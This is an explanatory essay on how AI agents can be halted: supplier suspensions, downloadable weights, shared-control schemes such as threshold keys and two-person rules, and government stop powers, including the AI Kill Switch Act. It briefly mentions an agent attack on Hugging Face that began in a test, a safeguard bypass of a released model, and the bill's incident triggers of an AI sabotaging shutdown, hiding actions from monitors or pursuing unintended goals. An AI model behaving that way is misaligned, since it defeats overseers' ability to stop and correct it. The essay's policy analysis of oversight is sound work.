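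In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. On 6 August The Guardian had reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered by mass surveillance. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said its terms prohibited such use. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

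The halt was narrow. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, informed the ministry, and continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. But the halt came seven weeks after The Guardian's report, and intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

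Smith also conceded that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get, because Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. It relied on its own business records. This weakens the claim that suppliers see misuse across their customers. How much a supplier sees depends on what it has promised not to look at, and customers have good reasons to want such promises.

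### Notice, reasons and appeals

Anthropic cut off access for Belo, an Argentine company, without warning in April 2026, sending only an email about an unspecified breach of its usage policy. Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. Belo's complaint had spread widely on social media by then, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the publicity had influenced the decision. NDTV reports that Anthropic had wrongly identified a violation.

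Nobody outside the suppliers can say how common such mistakes are. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. But appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans. Some of the users who didn't appeal had presumably broken the rules or opened throwaway accounts, while others may have given up. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collects similar complaints from OpenAI's customers on 7 November, some of whom lost access to saved chats, but labels the complaints unverified.

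Suppliers can fairly reply that they publish their rules and that customers accept them. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's consumer terms from May 2026, in which Anthropic promises to try to give notice except in certain circumstances, such as preventing harm. The site also quotes OpenAI's terms, which allow a suspension when OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that it is necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI also promises to try to give notice. The file-storage company Box reserves the right to close an account at any time and for any reason, so the AI companies' terms are not the harshest in the software business.

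The exception makes sense for cases like the September 2025 attack. Warning the attackers would have given them time to copy more data and open new accounts, and explaining in detail how Anthropic caught them would help them avoid detection next time. The exception is harder to justify for an established company with 60 employees. A supplier could suspend such a customer's riskiest activity and call its office before cutting off all access.

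Anthropic's terms for business customers allow it to suspend access for misuse, and also when serving the customer would become materially more expensive or when one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts off something it needs. According to the version that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses a suspension causes the customer. A supplier that wrongly suspends a customer may lose that customer's business and some goodwill, but the customer bears the losses from the interrupted work.

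Anthropic's stated appeal process has improved. According to its help page, members of a paused organisation can now request a review with a button, and banned individual subscribers can export their data, with some restrictions. Anthropic also says it may warn business customers when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds, but it doesn't give the thresholds. A company that offers Claude to thousands of its own users could therefore receive a warning because of a few of them. Anthropic apologises on the page for slow replies, and the people who review appeals work for Anthropic, which imposed the bans.

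When a supplier cuts off access, an operator whose business depends on the agent needs someone independent to appeal to and a deadline for an answer. Suppliers could offer both without giving advance notice that could help attackers.

### Models that anyone can download

A supplier can halt a model by revoking access only while the customer needs something from the supplier. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model without contacting the company that made it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the companies that have published weights. An operator running such a model sends no requests to its maker, so the maker has no access key to cancel and no traffic to monitor for misuse. The maker can remove the file from its website or withdraw the licence, but existing copies will keep working. A supplier also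 cannot cut off someone who is running stolen weights from a private model.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also retrain it to remove safeguards. The harness, the other half of an agent, is just as easy to obtain. Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse describes downloadable attack programs, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the software the espionage group used in 2025. An attacker who connected one to a downloaded model would have no AI supplier that could cut off access.

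If the attacker rents computers, the cloud company can still close the account. But it would have to notice the problem first, and a cloud company that has promised not to read its customers' data, as Microsoft has, sees much less than a supplier that checks every request. If the attacker owns enough computers, there is no cloud company that can cut them off.

Honest operators have reasons to use downloadable models too. After Belo's suspension, its executive Patricio Molina advised others never to depend on a single supplier. Some readers recommended adding a second supplier, and others recommended running a model on the company's own machines. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the latter means buying and running the equipment, and that Claude seemed well ahead for programming and automation. For now, that lead gives many operators a reason to stay with a supplier that can cut them off, though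 each mistaken suspension makes leaving more attractive.

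## Several people who must agree

The contractor who deactivated President Trump's Twitter account needed nobody's permission. A two-person rule would probably have kept the account online, because a second employee would have had to confirm the deactivation and would have recognised the name. At the catering company, such a rule might let the head of purchasing stop the ordering agent only if the owner agreed.

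Requiring several people to agree makes most sense where a wrongful halt would do great damage. One person can take a bribe, misread a screen or be in no state to decide. If two people must agree, a briber has to find a second willing person and risks approaching someone who calls the police. The second person may also catch the first one's mistake. The members can come from different organisations, so that a supplier cannot cut off a competitor unless someone with nothing to gain agrees. A company whose model runs agents in thousands of hospitals and banks would be reckless to let a single employee switch them all off, though requiring agreement may be excessive for a system used in a kitchen.

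When several people must agree to halt a system, any one of them can prevent the halt by refusing or by missing the phone call. The best-known two-person rule mostly avoids this problem because it governs a different kind of decision.

### Two people at every nuclear weapon

The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to prevent a lone person from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. The rule covers maintenance and transport as well as launch. Equipment in missile launch centres helps enforce it. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the crew must turn two keys within a short interval, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

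US Air Force instruction AFI 91-104 requires more than the presence of a second person. Both people must have passed a reliability screening programme, completed safety training and been assigned to the task, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. The Air Force counts it as a violation if one person alone in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing. The US Department of Energy has a similar requirement for its own work on nuclear explosives, where both people need the technical knowledge to recognise an incorrect operation.

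These rules prevent an unauthorised start. If the two people disagree, or one of them doesn't turn up, the weapon stays where it is, which is normally the safe outcome. Requiring two people to approve halting an AI agent has the opposite effect, because if they disagree, the dangerous agent keeps running and goes on ordering jars. The equivalent of the nuclear rule would require two people to agree before an agent starts, receives new permissions or restarts after a halt.

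The nuclear rules also allow for someone who needs to act quickly. The Air Force allows a breach of the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon. The designers of the Minuteman missile system also made it easier to cancel a launch than to order one. Each squadron had five launch centres, and a launch command from a single centre only started a timer. A crew in any of the other centres could cancel the command before the timer ran out.

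Shared control over halts is reasonable for systems that are dangerous to stop, such as those running a chemical plant or an electricity grid, because a second opinion is then worth some delay. But most agents in use today write software or buy supplies and can restart with little loss. Stopping one of these by mistake is less dangerous than stopping it too late, and requiring agreement would make late halts more likely.

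### Splitting a key into shares

A written procedure can require two people to agree, but an engineer with the password can ignore it. Cryptography can enforce the requirement. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. The method builds on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

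Suppose the caterer wants any two of three people to be able to recover the secret number 9. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 13, so 14 counts as 1 and −4 counts as 9. Thirteen is prime, so division always works. The caterer picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 9 + 7x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each person receives the height at a different point.

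| Holder | x | 9 + 7x | Share (remainder after division by 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Head of purchasing | 2 | 23 | 10 |
| Engineer | 3 | 30 | 4 |

If the head of purchasing is on a plane, the owner and the engineer can still recover the secret. The line rises from 3 to 4 over the two steps between their shares, so twice the slope must equal 1. The slope is therefore 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which counts as 1. Going back one step from the owner's point gives the secret: 3 − 7 = −4, which counts as 9.

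The owner cannot work out the secret alone. A share of 3 at x = 1 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 3, a secret of 1 with a slope of 2, and so on through all thirteen possible secrets. Each secret fits exactly one slope, and the caterer chose the slope at random, so the owner has no reason to prefer one secret to another. To require three people, the caterer would use a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and requiring more people takes a curve of higher degree. Real systems use primes nearly eighty digits long, which allow far too many possible secrets to guess.

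To protect a halt command, the caterer would make the secret a signing key, a number that produces digital signatures anyone can check with a matching public number. The caterer would put the public number into a gate outside the agent, through which all the agent's actions must pass. The gate closes when it receives a correctly signed order to halt. The order must name the system and carry a date or serial number, or someone could keep a copy and use it to stop the agent again later.

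Shamir's method has a weakness. The holders must combine their shares to use the key, so the computer they use briefly contains the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and software combines the parts into an ordinary signature without assembling the key. One such method, FROST, has had a published specification since 2024.

The same technique suits a restart command better. After a halt, the gate stays closed until two of the three people sign an order naming the corrected version of the program. If one of them is slow to answer, the agent stays off a little longer, which leaves some work undone but doesn't let any harm continue.

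The caterer could also have the gate open only while it holds a signed permit that expires daily. Two of the three people must then sign each new permit to keep the agent running, and any two can stop it by refusing. In general, if k of n signatures are required, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the agent, so requiring all three signatures would let any one person stop it. However, refusals have no effect until the current permit expires, and the agent may order many jars before then.

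The mathematics protects only the gate. An engineer with full control of the gate's server can replace the public number. The cloud company can still turn off the whole machine, which may help the caterer if two of the three holders don't answer their phones.

### The key at the root of the internet

The largest public example of shared control over a key has been part of the domain name system since 2010. This system translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check that nobody has forged the address. The signatures form a chain that starts with a single key, which the nonprofit ICANN keeps at two sites, in Virginia and California.

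Copies of the key sit inside tamper-resistant devices. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a participant in the key signing ceremonies. ICANN holds these ceremonies about four times a year. A month or two before each one, the company Verisign sends ICANN a file with the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The participants use the key to sign these public keys in front of outside auditors, and ICANN broadcasts the event.

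Each site has seven cryptographic officers, volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, specifies in *Key Ceremony Roles* that activating a device takes three of the seven smart cards issued for it. The cards and the devices are in separate safes, each opened by a different employee. Using a device therefore requires both the officers and ICANN's staff. Seven other people hold shares that would help ICANN rebuild its access to the key after a disaster, and five of them would have to take part.

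The holders live far apart by design. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people from Brazil, Canada, Nepal and the United States among those who have served. The distance makes it hard for one government to pressure enough of them, but it also means most have to fly to a ceremony.

Up to four of a site's seven officers can be missing without stopping a ceremony. LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, names four who took part in the 57th ceremony, in April 2025. ICANN also keeps the day after a ceremony free in case something goes wrong, as the schedule for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) shows. In February 2020 a safe in California would not open and a locksmith had to drill into it, delaying the ceremony by four days. That April the pandemic kept the officers at home, so several sent ICANN the keys to their card boxes and followed the ceremony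 by video. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three in case nobody could travel for a while.

ICANN could absorb a four-day delay because it prepares the signatures weeks before anyone needs them, but nobody has weeks to arrange a halt. The root key is a better model for the expiring permit, since the system needs the officers' agreement to keep running. If they failed to meet for long enough, the signatures would expire, and computers that check them would begin to reject answers for the whole internet. An AI operator that copied the arrangement would need to prepare its approvals equally far ahead, or its agents would stop whenever travel delays kept officers from meeting on time.

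### Whether the second person catches the mistake

Three people can attend a ceremony without all of them thinking about the decision. The best evidence on whether a second person catches mistakes comes from hospitals, where many wards require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient.

In a 2020 systematic review, Koyama and colleagues found only thirteen studies with usable figures, and rated three of them as good. None measured harm to patients. Three were randomised trials, and all three pointed in favour of double-checking, though each has a flaw:

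- The largest, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients in Australia, which switched between single and double checks. Nurses made 2.12 errors per thousand doses with a double-check and 2.98 with a single one. The researchers relied partly on voluntary reports, and errors fell on all the wards during the study, possibly because the staff knew about it.
- A 2016 trial followed 5,238 insulin injections in a US hospital. Errors were less common with double-checking, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the fact that each nurse gave many injections. Nurses in the double-check group also reported their own errors anonymously, while reviewers searched the records of the other group.
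- In a 2018 simulation, researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. A dose error was caught by 33% in the double-check group and 9% in the single-check group, and a wrong drug by 100% and 54%. The two groups handled different drugs, however, and nurses may be more careful with insulin in any case.

Outside the trials, a well-conducted study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. But the nurses were not randomly assigned to check alone or in pairs, so other differences may explain the gap.

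A larger study at a children's hospital in Sydney suggests why the results are so mixed. In 2016 trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses separately, without telling each other what they expected to find. They did so for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. The observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. They found 72 errors per hundred doses with a double-check and 71 per hundred without a complete one. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

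When the policy made double-checking optional, nurses in the same study chose it for about a quarter of doses. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per hundred, compared with 37 for the rest. Less experienced nurses asked for these checks more often, so perhaps a second opinion helps most when someone wants one. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful.

Double-checking seems to be even harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could have caught before the medicine reached the simulated child, but none was caught. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't notice the error.

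The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, defended independent double checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies are scarce but still recommended using the checks selectively. This is reasonable, because a lack of good evidence for independent checks is not evidence against them, and almost nobody in Sydney was performing them. But a safeguard that trained staff perform correctly 1% of the time has a practical problem, whatever its merits in theory. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen studies, found that nurses skipped checks when they were interrupted or busy, when no second nurse was free, or when the risk seemed low.

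An operator that asks two people to approve a halt should expect the second to defer to the first. If a caterer's head of purchasing tells the owner that the ordering agent is malfunctioning and asks for approval to halt it, the owner will probably approve without opening the order log. The second approval then delays the halt without adding an independent opinion. To get one, the caterer would have to show the owner the orders before the head of purchasing's verdict. That takes longer, so it makes more sense for a restart, or for a halt that would itself be dangerous.

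### A second person in the cockpit

Airlines have argued for eleven years about a different use of a second person. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European aviation regulator, EASA, published a temporary recommendation, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It asked airlines to reassess the risk and keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. In practice, a flight attendant would come in when one pilot went to the toilet.

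Pilots disliked the measure. EASA received 3,784 responses to a survey, 86% of them from individual pilots, and drew a weighted sample of 268 so that pilots would not dominate the results. According to its *Summary of survey results* (2016), 165 of the 268 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, and 81 did. Respondents worried most about security, and also mentioned distraction and the extra work for cabin crew. EASA warned that the answers might not represent the industry. In July 2016 it let each airline decide based on its assessment.

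German airlines dropped the two-person cockpit rule in April 2017. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports that their association argued that opening the door more often would help hijackers, and compared 1,074 hijackings since 1931 with four pilot suicides. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of those hijackings happened before airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001, and a reinforced door kept the Germanwings captain out.

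On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa Airbus was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board when the captain left for the toilet. Thirty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot had a seizure. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's air accident investigation body, CIAIAC, describes how the co-pilot involuntarily pressed switches and a rudder pedal while the autopilot kept the aircraft on course. The captain returned about eight minutes after leaving, tried the normal door code five times, and then used the emergency code. The co-pilot opened the door before the emergency timer ran out, and the captain landed safely in Madrid. The aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. Lufthansa had dropped an earlier requirement for a second person in the cockpit. The investigators concluded that a second person could have noticed the seizure, raised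 the alarm and opened the door.

EASA reinstated its two-person cockpit recommendation in May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites experience from countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, and finds that the policy has not created risks greater than the one it addresses. Airlines may still leave one person alone in the cockpit if they show that another arrangement is equally safe. EASA also stresses that incapacitated pilots and deliberate crashes are very rare, so the case for the policy rests on a handful of incidents.

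EASA wants the flight attendant in the cockpit to operate the door, report an emergency and leave the controls alone. The attendant doesn't approve the pilot's decisions, but is useful because they can call for help or let the captain in when the pilot cannot or will not. An AI operator could copy this by putting two people on watch and letting either of them halt the agent. If both had to agree, a watcher who had collapsed, or who wanted the harm to continue, would block the halt.

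### Emergency pauses on blockchains

Blockchains are the closest precedent for groups halting software together. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and validators are the people or companies that run the computers approving new entries. Normally no single validator can switch off the ledger, so halting it requires some form of agreement, which validators often have to reach while a thief is moving money.

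On 6 October 2022 an attacker used two forged withdrawals to make BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, issue two million of its tokens, then worth about $570 million. The chain had 44 validators in different time zones, 26 of them active, and its staff contacted them one by one. They stopped the chain roughly four hours after the first withdrawal and an hour and a half after the second. BNB Chain acknowledged that contacting so many people had delayed the halt. By then the attacker had moved an estimated $100 million to $110 million to other blockchains, but most of the rest was stuck.

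As a response to theft, the halt was a success, but everyone else who used the chain had to wait about eight hours for it to restart. Critics saw the halt as proof that BNB Chain was less decentralised than it advertised. They had a point, but a more independent group of validators would presumably have taken longer to persuade.

Validators on another blockchain, Sui, carried out a narrower halt in May 2025. An attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Cetus disabled its main trading pools 27 minutes after the attack began, without waiting for anybody else, but most of the money had already gone. About two hours later the validators began refusing transactions from the attacker's accounts. This froze about $162 million while the rest of the network kept running. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, another blockchain.

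Freezing the stolen money on Sui required much less agreement than moving it again. A transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the voting weight, so those with just over a third can block one by refusing. Taking the money back from the attacker required a change to Sui's software, and the validators held a formal vote, which passed a week after the theft with about 91% of the voting weight in favour.

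Justin Bons, founder of the investment firm Cyber Capital, accused the validators of colluding to censor transactions and said the freeze showed that Sui was centralised. Validators who can freeze a thief's account can also freeze a dissident's, and a government that knows this may order them to. Sui's supporters replied that each validator had decided for itself.

Requiring agreement worked much less well at Compound, a lending service on Ethereum whose rules change only by a vote of its token holders. In September 2021, an update they had approved began paying some users far too much in rewards, putting about $80 million at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch the payments off and that any correction had to go through a seven-day voting process. Everyone could see the fault, and some users kept collecting the money. On 3 October, before a fix could take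 effect, somebody triggered a routine function that put roughly another $65 million at risk.

Compound had an emergency committee, but it had no power over rewards. The committee could suspend new loans without a vote, and only a vote of the token holders could resume them.

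## A government agency with power to order a halt

Compound's token holders could at least vote to stop the faulty payments, but people harmed by an AI agent often have no vote, contract or account with the company that runs it. Hugging Face could not make OpenAI stop the agents that attacked it. An operator that sells an agent's work has a strong reason to keep the agent running, because the operator loses money every hour the agent is halted and may pay nothing for the harm.

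A government agency could order a halt on behalf of these outsiders. It earns nothing from the system, and its government has to face voters. It can also give orders to several companies at once, which helps when an agent uses one company's model, another's server and a third's payment service. Voluntary cooperation has worked less reliably. Perez recounts how antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a coalition against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. One participant recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

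Competition is another reason to involve a government. If two suppliers' models share a weakness, a supplier that withdraws its model alone will lose customers to the other. A government order to both removes that disadvantage. The suppliers' published promises don't replace such an order. In the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Perez found commitments to delay or withhold models but no commitment to build a means of stopping one that is already running.

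The argument for giving a government agency this power is weaker when the harm stays inside the company. The caterer pays for its own surplus jars, so no official needs to intervene.

### Powers that exist today

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system, and only three of those seven apply while the system is running: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

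| Provision | Who holds the power or duty | What they can or must do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system for its operator | Interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The overseer's judgement |
| EU, article 26(5) | The operator | Suspend its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to think that use may present a risk, even when it follows the instructions |
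| EU, articles 79 and 82 | A national market surveillance authority | Require the company to correct, withdraw or recall a system | A finding, after an evaluation, that the system presents a risk |
| EU, article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Require a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |
| South Korea, article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
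| Vietnam, article 12 | The responsible state agencies | Require suspension, recall or reassessment of a system | A serious incident |
| Vietnam, article 35 | The state authority for AI | Request suspension or termination of a system that predates the law | A risk of serious harm |

In the EU, the operator's staff control an AI system's stop button, and no public authority may press it or order them to. Authorities can instead decide whether a product stays on the market, but they act slowly. A company can have up to 15 working days to correct a dangerous system. A supplier has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died, and two for some of the most serious kinds.

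Article 93 is the EU power most like a supplier revoking access to its own model. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, withdrawing the model would cut off every European agent that relies on it, including agents that had done nothing wrong. A supplier that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea's power looks much faster, and it doesn't depend on the company admitting to a problem. But any central government agency may use it, and none is responsible for preparing to use it. The science minister can recommend, but not require, that companies build an emergency shutdown mechanism, so an agency could order a company to activate one it hasn't built. The company may also refuse the order if it has "good cause".

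Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national ones. After a serious incident, developers and providers must suspend or recall the system if necessary, and the state can order them to do so without waiting for them to fail in this duty. Officials can act on a risk alone, without a serious incident, only against older systems during a transition period that starts in March 2026 and lasts 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

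The other four binding laws provide less direct ways to halt a system. China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. South Korea's newer AI law lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. California's law requires a supplier to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. The fourth law covers human-like chatbots in China.

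The United States has no federal law on halting AI. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and specifies that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither state gives the officials who receive these reports the power to stop a system.

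### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US government has halted two AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department gave the company a reported 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable and to Mythos 5, its less restricted version.

The department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. US export law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access, including the cyber-defenders it had given access to Mythos.

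Perez reports that the government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

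The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass. After the government checked the fix, Anthropic restored access on 30 June and redeployed Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The episode is good evidence that a government can halt a widely used model within hours, provided that the supplier runs it and obeys. It offers little evidence that the government will choose the right moment, because outsiders who haven't seen the finding cannot tell whether officials prevented something serious or took a useful product from everyone over a minor flaw.

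Anthropic had an interest in objecting, but Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar criticism. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the order showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

### Aircraft, robotaxis and oil rigs

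Agencies have been halting other machines for longer. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both cases, automatic flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March. Its order took effect immediately, before investigators had established the cause, and let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

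The FAA was more than two days late in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency told airlines how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It had the authority, the expertise and a written estimate of the danger, but it did not ground the aircraft in time to save the passengers on the second flight.

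The FAA handled the fleet's return much better. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft stayed on the ground until its airline had installed the new software and made the other required repairs. Pilots also needed new training. Perez notes that the order set no date for the fleet's return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. The FAA wanted proof that the known risk was gone. An AI agency could use the same test, although it is harder to show that a model's faulty behavior is gone than that an airline has installed new software.

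California's Department of Motor Vehicles can halt a company's whole fleet of driverless cars by suspending its permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October but let the company continue testing with a human at the wheel.

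The 22-day delay had a lot to do with access to evidence. The department said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video that included the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the same crash with federal investigators. A company can delay a regulator that relies on it for facts, and an AI agency would rely on suppliers' logs even more heavily than the department relied on Cruise's cameras.

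A regulator can sometimes avoid a halt. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more driver alerts and restrictions, and they all stayed on the road.

Courts can overturn a halt that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. In June a federal judge blocked the suspension, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He criticised the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

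The department withdrew the order and issued another with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because he had blocked only the original order, not the department's power to issue another. By then the halt had done economic damage, though estimates of the damage differ. One that Perez cites puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. A government study in September 2010 expected a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000.

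The judge's objection would be weaker against an order to withdraw one AI model. Copies of a model share the same weights, much as the 737 MAXs shared the same software, so a fault found in one copy is probably present in the others. The objection would be stronger against an order to stop every agent built on the model, because an agent that can only read recipes is less dangerous than one that can move money.

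### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the Department of Homeland Security authority to throttle rogue AI systems. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. The sponsors also cited the events of 12 June when they announced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

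The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. The caterer would fall far below the limit, but its supplier might be covered.

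Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider both less drastic steps, such as slowing a system or switching to an earlier version, and the risk that a halt would disrupt critical infrastructure.

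The Secretary, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these counts as an incident if it happens outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
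- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Perez objects that the Secretary could act only after an incident was complete, not when harm was imminent. That is true of deaths and damage, but the other three conditions don't require anyone to be hurt. An agent that hid its activity from a monitor would qualify immediately. The definition may be too broad. Its examples of loss of control include a system changing its "operational rules" without permission, which a coding agent might do by editing its own settings file. The bill limits this risk by requiring any order to be proportionate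 to the incident.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

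The bill's most surprising omission is the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the exemption could stop applying once an agent acts outside the test environment, so that an attack on a real company would count as an incident even if the developer was running a test.

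The bill also sets no expiry date for a halt order and does not require the Secretary to say what the company must do to restart. The FAA's orders on the 737 MAX had no expiry date either, but airlines eventually received a list of repairs. The Secretary's orders would apply only to the company that operates the technology, not to the cloud company whose server runs the agent's program or the payment service that is still processing its requests. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might hear of a runaway agent long after it had finished.

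Perez proposes an emergency power that would cover cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and their tools. Each order would state the activity to stop, the reasons, the conditions for resuming and who could certify that those conditions had been met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. The companies involved would agree on a plan before deployment, so that officials would not have to work out during an emergency which company controls the queue. This is a better design than the bill's, though it would require a great deal of an agency that doesn't yet exist in any practical sense.

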